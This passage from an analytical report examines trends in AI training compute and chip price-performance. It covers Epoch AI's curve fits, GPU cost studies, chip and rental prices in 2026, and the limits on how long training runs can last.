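A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents a constant growth rate. To test whether the rate had changed, Epoch AI also fitted a kinked line, whose two straight pieces have different slopes and meet at a break point, and a broken line, whose two pieces don't have to meet. It also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

A more flexible curve will always fit the existing data at least as well, even if the extra bend only follows random scatter. Epoch AI therefore compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a score that penalises complexity. For a fit of this kind it is, apart from a constant,

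BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* × ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the curve and *k* is the number of quantities the fit has to choose. A straight line needs two of these, a level and a slope. A kinked line needs four: a level, two slopes and the date of the break. Lower scores are better, so a bend has to reduce the distances enough to pay for the extra quantities. Epoch AI tried different break dates and kept the one with the lowest score, ruling out any that left fewer than ten models on one side.

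For all notable models, the straight line had the best (lowest) score, at 1,352 against 1,358 for the kinked line. But the kinked line scored best in 42% of the bootstrap samples, and Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had sped up. For the running top ten, a line with either kind of break scored better than the straight line in every sample, and the hyperbolic curve scored worse than all the others.

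The details of the fit depend on whether two related programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. In 2024 Epoch AI described them as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. It left both out of its preferred estimate because it regarded them as untypical, since most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. The BIC scores below can be compared within each column but not between columns, because the two columns use different data.

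| Curve for the running top ten | BIC without the two AlphaGo models | Recent growth | BIC with them | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 222.4 | 5.3x | 239.3 | 5.3x |
| Kinked line | 201.5 | 4.2x | 201.4 | 3.3x |
| Broken line | 203.2 | 4.8x | 195.1 | 4.4x |

The two AlphaGo models barely change the slope of a straight line because they fall near the middle of the period. On a kinked line, they sit close to the bend and raise it, so growth looks faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. This lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3x a year, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x, which Epoch AI reports as the result of including the AlphaGo models. But by Epoch AI's own scores, a broken line, whose pieces need not meet, fits the same data better and gives recent growth of 4.4x a year. The lowest estimate for recent years therefore requires both including the two outliers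 and requiring the pieces of the line to meet.

The date of the kink is also uncertain. Without the AlphaGo models, the best estimate is January 2018, but the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The kink improves predictions only slightly. When Epoch AI repeatedly fitted the curves to nine tenths of the models and predicted the remaining tenth, the average squared error was 0.51 with the kink and 0.53 without it. There is good evidence that growth slowed during these years, but the size of the change is much less certain.

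A year earlier, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had found a similar bend in Epoch AI's data. Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, included models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. The BIC favoured a kinked line over a straight one by 32 points, where a difference of 5 to 10 counts as strong evidence. Lohn took this as a sign that diminishing returns were making developers reluctant to keep scaling. He also noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

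Epoch AI replied that Lohn's definition was more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten list. For example, at the estimate researchers used then, AlphaGo Zero took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so every later model needed at least 2 × 10^22 FLOP to count under Lohn's definition. According to Epoch AI's current table of notable models, no other model reached that threshold until September 2019. Lohn's selection would have had a gap of nearly two years right after its highest early points. But Epoch AI also found a slowdown with its own definition, so it disagrees with Lohn mainly about what came afterwards. In its reading, growth in frontier training compute slowed from a very fast rate to about 4x a year and then stayed there.

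Epoch AI has since revised its table to list AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, hundreds of times lower than before, but does not explain the change. The new figures may leave out the simulated games. If they are the right ones to use, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet rather than 300,000 times, and it was not the largest model of its day. Lyzhov's plateau also disappears, because GPT-3 then took almost 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero instead of 1.5 times.

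The slowdown does not depend on these two models. OpenAI estimates that Google's translation system of September 2016 took about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which works out to a doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate is rough because it includes a guessed factor of about 30 for the extra data in the production version. From the translation system to GPT-3, compute rose about 47-fold in 44 months, a doubling every eight months. Comparing single models cannot replace a fit, but the result agrees in direction with Epoch AI's fit without the AlphaGo models.

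The cause of the slowdown is unclear. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. In its account, training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. Sevilla and colleagues had listed other possible reasons for slow growth among the models they classed as large-scale: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. The shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018, but it could have slowed growth in later years.

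### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could have predicted the training compute of later models, which is called retrodiction. It started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and came out in May 2020, and projected forward to the release dates of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The last two columns apply the same calculation to growth of 3x and 7x a year.

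| Model | Estimated compute | Predicted at 4x a year | At 5x | At 3x | At 7x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 30 × 10^25 |

Both estimates fall between the predictions for 4x and 5x annual growth. They imply that training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

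This is a weak test because the 4x to 5x range was fitted partly to the models being predicted. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test using only data available before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so a forecaster in 2020 could have defended any rate from 3x to 7x. For Gemini Ultra, predictions from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 20. A forecaster interested in the largest models would naturally have chosen the frontier rate and predicted about six times too much compute. The slowdown after 2018 had already begun by 2020, but there were too few models to show it clearly.

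GPT-4's compute is also poorly known. Epoch AI classes its estimate as speculative, a grade with a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction. An error that large would put annual growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 anywhere from 1.3x to 15x. The close match with the predictions is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the rate was nearer 4x or 5x.

### The definition behind the current 5x figure

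Based on these results, Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and a starting point for forecasts. It later refitted the frontier trend since 2018 and got 4.2x a year. The estimate barely changed when it used the top 5 or 15 models instead of the top 10, or started in 2017 or 2019.

The 5x figure on Epoch AI's dashboard covers only the top five language models since 2020. It is easy to confuse with the 2024 study's 5.3x, which covers AI systems of every kind since 2010, including the years of fast growth before the break. The study's closest equivalent is 5.0x, for the top ten language models since mid-2020.

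The word "frontier" also refers to different groups of models. In April 2025 Epoch AI's page on large models defined it as the top five by training compute at release, while its database page now uses the top ten. The database page also uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold rather than the Z-score used in 2022.

Training compute has grown by 4.2x a year for all frontier models since 2018 and by 5x a year for language models since 2020. Game-playing systems may explain part of the difference. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, both from 2019, used more compute than almost any language model of the time. They raise the early part of the wider series, which lowers its fitted growth rate, but they aren't in the language series. Over five years, compute grows about 1,300-fold at 4.2x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

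## What a dollar of AI chips buys

The counterpart to growth in training compute is growth in price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chip purchases buys:

price-performance = speed in FLOP/s / price in dollars

Even for a single chip, the FLOP/s a dollar buys depends on the number format and the price used. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for one in 2025, which gives 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which doubles that figure. On ordinary 32-bit numbers it is about 15 times slower than on 16-bit ones, which gives about 2.5 × 10^9. At the 2023 price of $30,000, all three figures would be 13% lower.

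These choices change the growth rate because they affect old and new chips differently. Older chips lack the circuits that make the H100 so fast on short numbers. The growth rate also depends on whether a researcher counts every chip on sale, only the best-value chip at each date, or the chips that AI developers bought.

### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021

In 2017 the research group AI Impacts collected launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and a few Intel processors. Among the best-value chips, speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 1.15x to 1.26x a year. AI Impacts checked this against archived graphics card prices and results from the website Passmark's own speed test, and got tenfold growth every 12 years. Both rates were far slower than the tenfold every four years that it gave for the previous 25 years.

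The data were poor. Sources used different speed tests, sometimes without naming them, and many machines had no clear launch price. AI Impacts also warned of a bias in its own work. It looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably gave believable results.

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two existing collections for Epoch AI into a much larger dataset of 470 GPU models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Each model counted once, regardless of sales. They left out earlier chips because they couldn't verify the speeds and because those chips predate the features that let GPUs do general-purpose computing. They estimated that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72 years) by fitting a straight line to its logarithm.

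Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then fitted two smaller groups. The doubling time was 2.07 years (interval 1.54 to 3.13) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, and 2.95 years (interval 2.54 to 3.52) for the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in the month they appeared. They suspected that the AI group improved faster partly because laboratories had become choosier. The older GPUs in that group were average value for their time, while the newest were among the best, so the trend reflected better selection as well as better chips. The difference from the full dataset was also not statistically significant, so they preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

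They compared their results with two popular rules. They took Moore's law to mean that speed doubles every two years. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. The comparison is loose because neither rule accounts for price, but Huang's law implies much faster improvement than they found.

Earlier studies of speed per dollar disagreed. In 2018, the Median Group found a doubling time of 1.5 years, but it corrected its estimates after Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reported problems with them. In 2019, Bergal found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for 16-bit arithmetic that combines a multiplication and an addition in one step. The 1.8-year estimate was based on only nine chips.

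| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, GPUs to 2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 1.15x–1.26x | 4x–10x |
| Bergal, 32-bit | 4.4 years | 1.17x | 5x |
| Bergal, combined 16-bit steps | 1.8 years | 1.47x | 47x |
| Median Group | 1.5 years | 1.59x | 100x |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 1.33x | 17x |
| The same, GPUs used for AI | 2.07 years | 1.40x | 28x |
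| The same, best value each month | 2.95 years | 1.26x | 10x |
| Moore's law (speed only) | 2 years | 1.41x | 32x |
| Huang's law (speed only) | 1.08 years | 1.90x | 625x |

### Number formats, tensor cores and memory

The 2022 study used 32-bit speeds because they were available for most GPUs in its dataset. AI developers were already moving to shorter numbers, and chip makers were redesigning their chips to support them. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, Epoch AI, 2023) covers 47 chips that researchers had used for notable AI experiments since 2010. Its 32-bit trends were similar to those in the 2022 study, with speed doubling every 2.3 years and speed per dollar every 2.1 years. But chips with dedicated support for shorter numbers ran, on average, about 8 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and about 13 times faster on 8-bit integers. For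 the H100, the gains were 15-fold and 30-fold.

Circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Short numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. These savings alone don't explain a 15-fold gain from halving the length. Much of the rest comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers under a single instruction. Neural networks consist mostly of this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia also optimised the H100 for short formats, so its 32-bit speed is a poor guide to what the chip can do.

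An eightfold gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate. Studies based only on 32-bit speeds omit this gain, while those based on each chip's fastest format count it as steady growth. But number formats can be halved only a few times, and there is little room left after going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. Peak speeds in the shorter formats might also overstate the benefit for training, since too little precision makes the model less accurate.

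The choice of format also changes which chip is the best buy. In the 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best 32-bit price-performance. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Neither card was designed for large clusters, where chips also have to exchange data quickly, and the formula doesn't account for the speed of that exchange.

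Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Among the 47 chips, memory capacity doubled about every 4 years, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. At these rates, bandwidth grows about 5-fold in a decade, while arithmetic speed grows 20-fold. The ordinary connection between a chip and the rest of its server became only four times faster between 2011 and 2023, although NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips, is seven times faster than that connection on the H100. Because memory and connections have lagged, a chip with twice the peak speed can do less than twice the work. Shorter numbers also help here, because the same bandwidth carries more of them.

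### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

Epoch AI took a different approach in 2026. Instead of drawing a line through chip models, Epoch AI estimated how many units of 24 AI chips each vendor sold in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, and what buyers paid. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where *i* runs over the chips. This is the combined speed of everything sold divided by everything spent. A chip that few people bought hardly affects the result, while Nvidia's best sellers dominate it.

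Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. Its performance by this measure is the same on 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as an improvement. Training compute, however, is counted in operations, whatever their precision. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore up to double the FLOP per dollar, on top of the improvement Epoch AI measures.

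In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A line fitted to the quarterly figures gives the dashboard's growth rate of 49% a year (36% to 66%), or 45% without the inflation adjustment.

The first and last quarters show how the average works. The table gives spending in billions of 2025 dollars and performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

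| Chip | Spending, Q1 2023 | Performance per dollar | Spending, Q4 2025 | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | – | – | 15.51 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | – | – | 32.03 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | – | 1.34 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 1.63 | 5.88 |
| Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 9.00 | 2.42 |
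| All chips | 3.78 | 0.92 | 60.12 | 2.32 |

Average performance per dollar, weighted by spending on each chip, rose from 0.92 in the first quarter to 2.32 in the last, a factor of 2.5. The first-quarter average is the sum of each chip's spending times its performance per dollar (0.48 + 1.46 + 1.52 = 3.47), divided by total spending of 3.78. The last-quarter average is calculated the same way. The two quarters are 11 quarters (2.75 years) apart, so the annual growth factor is 2.5^(1/2.75), or 1.40x. Epoch AI's regression on the same data gives 1.49x.

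The two methods weight the eleven quarterly changes differently. An end-to-end comparison weights them equally, at about 9% each. In a regression on twelve evenly spaced points, the change after the *k*th point has a weight of *k*(12 − *k*)/286, which is about 4% for the first and last changes and almost 13% for the middle one. The regression therefore gives little weight to the 6% fall in the average at the start and the rise of only 2% at the end. The biggest rises, of 22% to 25% a quarter, came between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, where the weights are mostly above 9%. The starting point was also unusually high, because almost a third of the money that quarter went to the chips under "Other", which were better value than Nvidia's. Leaving out that quarter would raise the regression estimate to 1.57x.

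Neither rate describes a typical year. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year because buyers were replacing A100s with H100s, which delivered about a quarter more performance per dollar. In 2024 they also spent billions on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to almost four fifths a year later.

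The three years of data therefore contain one large jump between generations. The 90% interval doesn't account for how the rate would differ over a period with two such jumps or none, so a forecast of 49% a year is less certain than the interval implies.

A longer comparison gives some support for the regression's estimate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over the nine years between the P100's launch and the GB300's first recorded sales, performance grew 1.80x a year and price 1.21x, so performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year. The exact match with the regression is a coincidence, but a comparison over nine years is less sensitive to the timing of a single generation. The 2022 estimate for GPUs used in AI is also compatible,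 since its 95% interval of 1.25x to 1.57x a year overlaps with the newer estimate's interval.

### Peak speeds, profit margins and servers

Epoch AI's performance figures come from manufacturers' specifications, so they don't account for utilisation. Suppose a developer reaches 40% utilisation on H100s but only 21% on GB300s, the level the Beam developers reported for chips of the same generation. The GB300s would then do about 1.2 times as much useful arithmetic per dollar as the H100s, compared with the 2.3 times their specifications imply. Software for a new chip usually improves, so this gap may shrink.

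Peak speeds can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6x in a year, while the peak 8-bit speed of the installed chips had grown only 2.6x. This result can't be assumed to hold for training, where different parts of the system cause the delays.

Prices are harder to compare because Epoch AI measures them in two ways. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes the chip designer's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those chips it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This difference explains some of the apparent lead of Google's TPU v6e. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), Nvidia keeps 75%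 of its revenue after production costs, so on average it charges four times what its products cost to make. If that ratio applies to Nvidia's GB300, valuing the chip at production cost would raise its score from 2.33 to about 9, well above the TPU's 5.88.

The right price depends on who is paying. Google gets TPUs at close to cost, so the lower price is the relevant one when it trains its own models. A company that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin, which Epoch AI's figures leave out. The choice of price affects the industry average less than it affects the scores of individual chips, because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Doubling their prices would lower that quarter's average from 2.32 to 2.22 and the end-to-end growth rate from 1.40x to 1.38x. The effect would be somewhat different if the other TPUs, which Epoch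 AI groups under "Other", were also repriced.

A seller's margin can also change over time. Nvidia can charge tens of thousands of dollars for a chip because its manufacturer, TSMC, cannot make enough of them to meet demand. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, measured price-performance would double without any improvement in the chips. A rate of improvement based on sale prices therefore reflects changes in bargaining power as well as engineering progress.

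Finally, the price covers only the chip and the module it sits on. According to Epoch AI, the component costs exclude the network equipment, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power supply, land and buildings that a working system also needs. Leaving these out makes computing look cheaper than it is, but it could either understate or overstate the growth in price-performance. Suppose the rest of the system at first costs as much as the chip, and a new chip has three times the performance at 1.5 times the price. The chip's price-performance doubles. If the cost of the rest stays the same, price-performance for the whole system rises 2.4-fold. If the rest doubles in price, because a more powerful chip needs more electricity, cooling and networking, it rises only 1.7-fold.

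### Chip and memory prices in 2026

Memory was already the largest component cost of an AI chip at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's series stops. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If every component cost were off by as much as is plausible, the ranges would be 42–62% and 54–73%. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounted for only about 13%. A rise in memory prices can therefore make a chip considerably more expensive even if arithmetic keeps getting cheaper.

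Memory prices rose sharply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) projected that contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of server memory, would reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra component cost. In August, Fortune reported that manufacturers had told large customers to expect price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on Nvidia-based servers shipped from early 2027. A 15% price rise lowers performance per dollar by 13%, which cancels about four months of improvement at 49% a year.

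A price rise for existing chips doesn't have to lower the average computing power per dollar across all purchases, because buyers keep moving to better chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU it shipped was about 20% more powerful than three months earlier. Neither company publishes the prices needed to tell whether it was also better value.

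### Rented compute became more expensive

Many developers rent chips by the hour. Rental prices respond to shortages faster than purchase prices do, and they also cover the server, the building and the owner's profit. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a history of H100 rental prices in dollars per hour. The contract column shows the middle half of prices for one-year contracts. The composite combines prices from many cloud companies and gives the most weight to the largest.

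| Period | One-year contract | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

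The midpoint of the contract range fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, from $3.05 to $1.70. By April 2026 it was back at $2.40, about the same as two years earlier. The composite did not show this rise. SemiAnalysis notes that cloud companies often leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods and adjust them only after contract prices have moved. By February, H100s for immediate use had sold out, so a steady posted price did not mean that chips were available to rent.

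Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, and to the higher server prices, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new clusters. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals, but other sources also show rents rising later in the year. According to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose by 28% between May and November 2026. Rents rose by 22% on 12-month contracts and by 14% on 24-month contracts. Rents for older chips such as the H100 and A100 rose less.

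Renters can still get cheaper computing by moving to a newer chip, but the saving depends on the seller. The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices on 1 October, as reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Dividing the operations a chip can perform in an hour at its peak 16-bit speed by the hourly price gives the peak FLOP that a dollar rents:

| Chip | Price in September | Peak FLOP per dollar | Price from October | Peak FLOP per dollar |
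|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | 9.3 × 10^17 | $4.50 | 7.9 × 10^17 |
| B300 | $7.85 | 10.3 × 10^17 | $9.50 | 8.5 × 10^17 |

A customer who switched from the H100 to the much newer B300 when prices changed got 8% less peak computing per dollar than before. New chips compare better in SemiAnalysis' composite, where a B200 rents for $3.68 an hour and an H100 for $2.82. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so it delivers about 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar. Renting any given chip, however, was clearly more expensive in late 2026 than a year earlier.

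Prices for using AI models moved the other way. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices and GPU rents diverged during the year. A lower price per token is no evidence of cheaper chips, since developers can also lower it by making models use less computing per token. The rental market also shows some signs of slack. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups are quietly looking for tenants for servers they had committed to renting.

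Changes in rents affect the largest AI developers more slowly than they affect startups. The largest developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which fix the price for the full term and often cover clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more. They pay the higher rates when they need extra capacity at short notice or sign a contract for their next cluster.

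## Where the extra compute came from and what it implies for spending

A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much AI chip performance each year, while the compute in the largest training runs grows four to five times. Developers made up the difference by using more chips and running them for longer. The formula for estimating a run from its hardware separates these contributions:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

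The terms multiply, so their growth factors multiply too. If the number of chips doubles and runs last 1.5 times as long, compute triples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us calculate each term's share of the growth.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each term for 63 frontier models (by the top-ten definition) published since 2018. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

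| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | about 27% |
| Product of the three, model by model | 4.27x | 3.58x–4.93x | – |
| Training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | – |

For example, the share for the number of chips is ln 1.69 divided by the sum of the three logarithms, or 0.52/1.29.

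Multiplying the three separate rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x measured for training compute. The two figures differ because some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, and others do the reverse, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three terms for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the products, it got 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the measured rate. The separate rates are still less certain than their ranges imply, since the gap between 3.6x and 4.2x compounds to a factor of about two over five years.

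Utilisation is missing from the table because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. In those models, utilisation grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval from no growth to 1.2x, and would account for about 7% of the growth in compute. It can't contribute for long, because a developer starting at 40% would reach the theoretical maximum of 100% in less than ten years at that rate, and no real run gets close to it.

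Epoch AI measured speed per chip using the number format each developer reported. If a developer reported none, it usually assumed 16-bit numbers if the chip ran faster with them. The 1.41x therefore includes some of the one-time gain from moving to shorter numbers. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the figure to 1.6x. The number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth when the analysis covers the top five models instead of the top ten.

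Data on AI clusters give a similar picture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year. The speed of company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year when each chip is rated in its fastest number format. Multiplied by the 1.4x annual growth in the length of training runs, that gives 4.2x, the same as the measured growth in training compute. This check is only partly independent because the paper uses Epoch AI's data on chips and run lengths. Its dataset also covers just 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity.

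### Why training runs cannot lengthen for ever

According to Epoch AI's records, GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020, Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022 and GPT-4 took 95. Longer runs need no extra chips or power capacity, but they commit a developer to the chips and training methods it had at the start, while competitors who start later get better ones.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer with a fixed budget must finish by a deadline and decides when to buy chips and start. Suppose that what a dollar's worth of chips can do improves at a continuous rate *g* per year (the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor). If the run lasts *L* years, the compute per dollar is proportional to

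*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor is the time the chips spend working. The other is the penalty for buying them *L* years before the deadline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

*L* = 1 / *g*

A short delay *d* gives the developer chips that are better by a fraction *gd*, but shortens a run of length *L* by a fraction *d*/*L*. The developer therefore gains by waiting if *L* is longer than 1/*g*, and by starting sooner if it is shorter.

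With chip price-performance as the only thing that improves, the answer is very long. At the 2022 estimate of 0.28 per year, the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Training methods improve much faster than chips, however, and a developer usually has to settle on its methods before the run begins. Their rate of improvement therefore adds to *g*. Epoch AI later updated the calculation, assuming that better methods multiply the value of a given amount of compute by 3 each year and that price-performance grows 1.35x a year:

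*L* = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the optimum is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from how fast the methods improve. The optimum is about 12 months if they improve 2x a year and less than 6 months if they improve 6x a year. Using the newer figure of 1.49x for chips shortens the optimum only to 8.0 months.

When budgets are growing, a developer that has to buy all its chips before starting a run can also get a larger budget by waiting. In the 2022 calculation, this cut the optimal run length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI left budgets out of its update because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. An analysis added to the original article in May 2026 found that budgets still matter in that case, because the methods chosen at the start also determine how much the later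 chips can achieve. A developer expecting many more chips therefore has more reason to wait for better methods. With the 2022 rates, the optimal length in this case was 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's newer rates for chips and methods, and a hardware budget growing 2.4x to 3.4x a year, the same formula gives between six and seven months.

For the top five language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that run length had grown 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month optimum in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Among the most recent frontier runs of known length, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Llama 3.1 405B took 89 and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. If run length grew 1.4x a year from Grok 3, it would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028. None of these runs was much longer than GPT-4's, so runs may already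 have stopped getting longer, but few developers disclose run length and Epoch AI's table has no figure for a frontier model after Grok 3.

Developers don't seem to choose run lengths the way the model assumes. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the model with 95 past runs, which on average used GPUs about two and a half years old. Developers who cared mainly about compute per dollar would have bought newer ones. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually brings no better hardware. Chips also keep much of their value after a run ends. In reply, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the gain from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected runs to be limited to about a year.

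By the model's own formula, a three-month run gets about two thirds as much effective compute per dollar as an 8.6-month run. Developers might accept that modest loss to release an AI model more than five months sooner. The 8.6-month figure is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction of eventual run lengths, and most of the objections to it favor shorter runs. For example, using many chips briefly is more attractive if they remain useful afterwards.

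### What more chips would have to supply

If training compute grows 5x a year while runs lengthen 1.4x a year, the combined speed of the chips in a run has to grow 3.6x a year. Once runs stop lengthening, it has to grow 5x a year. With speed per chip rising 1.41x a year and utilisation constant, the number of chips would then have to grow about 3.5x a year instead of 2.5x. If the number of chips kept growing 2.5x a year, training compute would grow 3.6x a year, and after three years the largest run would have a little over a third of the compute expected from the old trend.

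Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a 2025 draft, made a similar comparison using individual models. It calculated how much compute each model's chips would have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year, while actual training compute grew 4.8x. The interval around the 3.2x estimate is wide, from 2.3x to 4.3x, because only 19 models had the necessary data.

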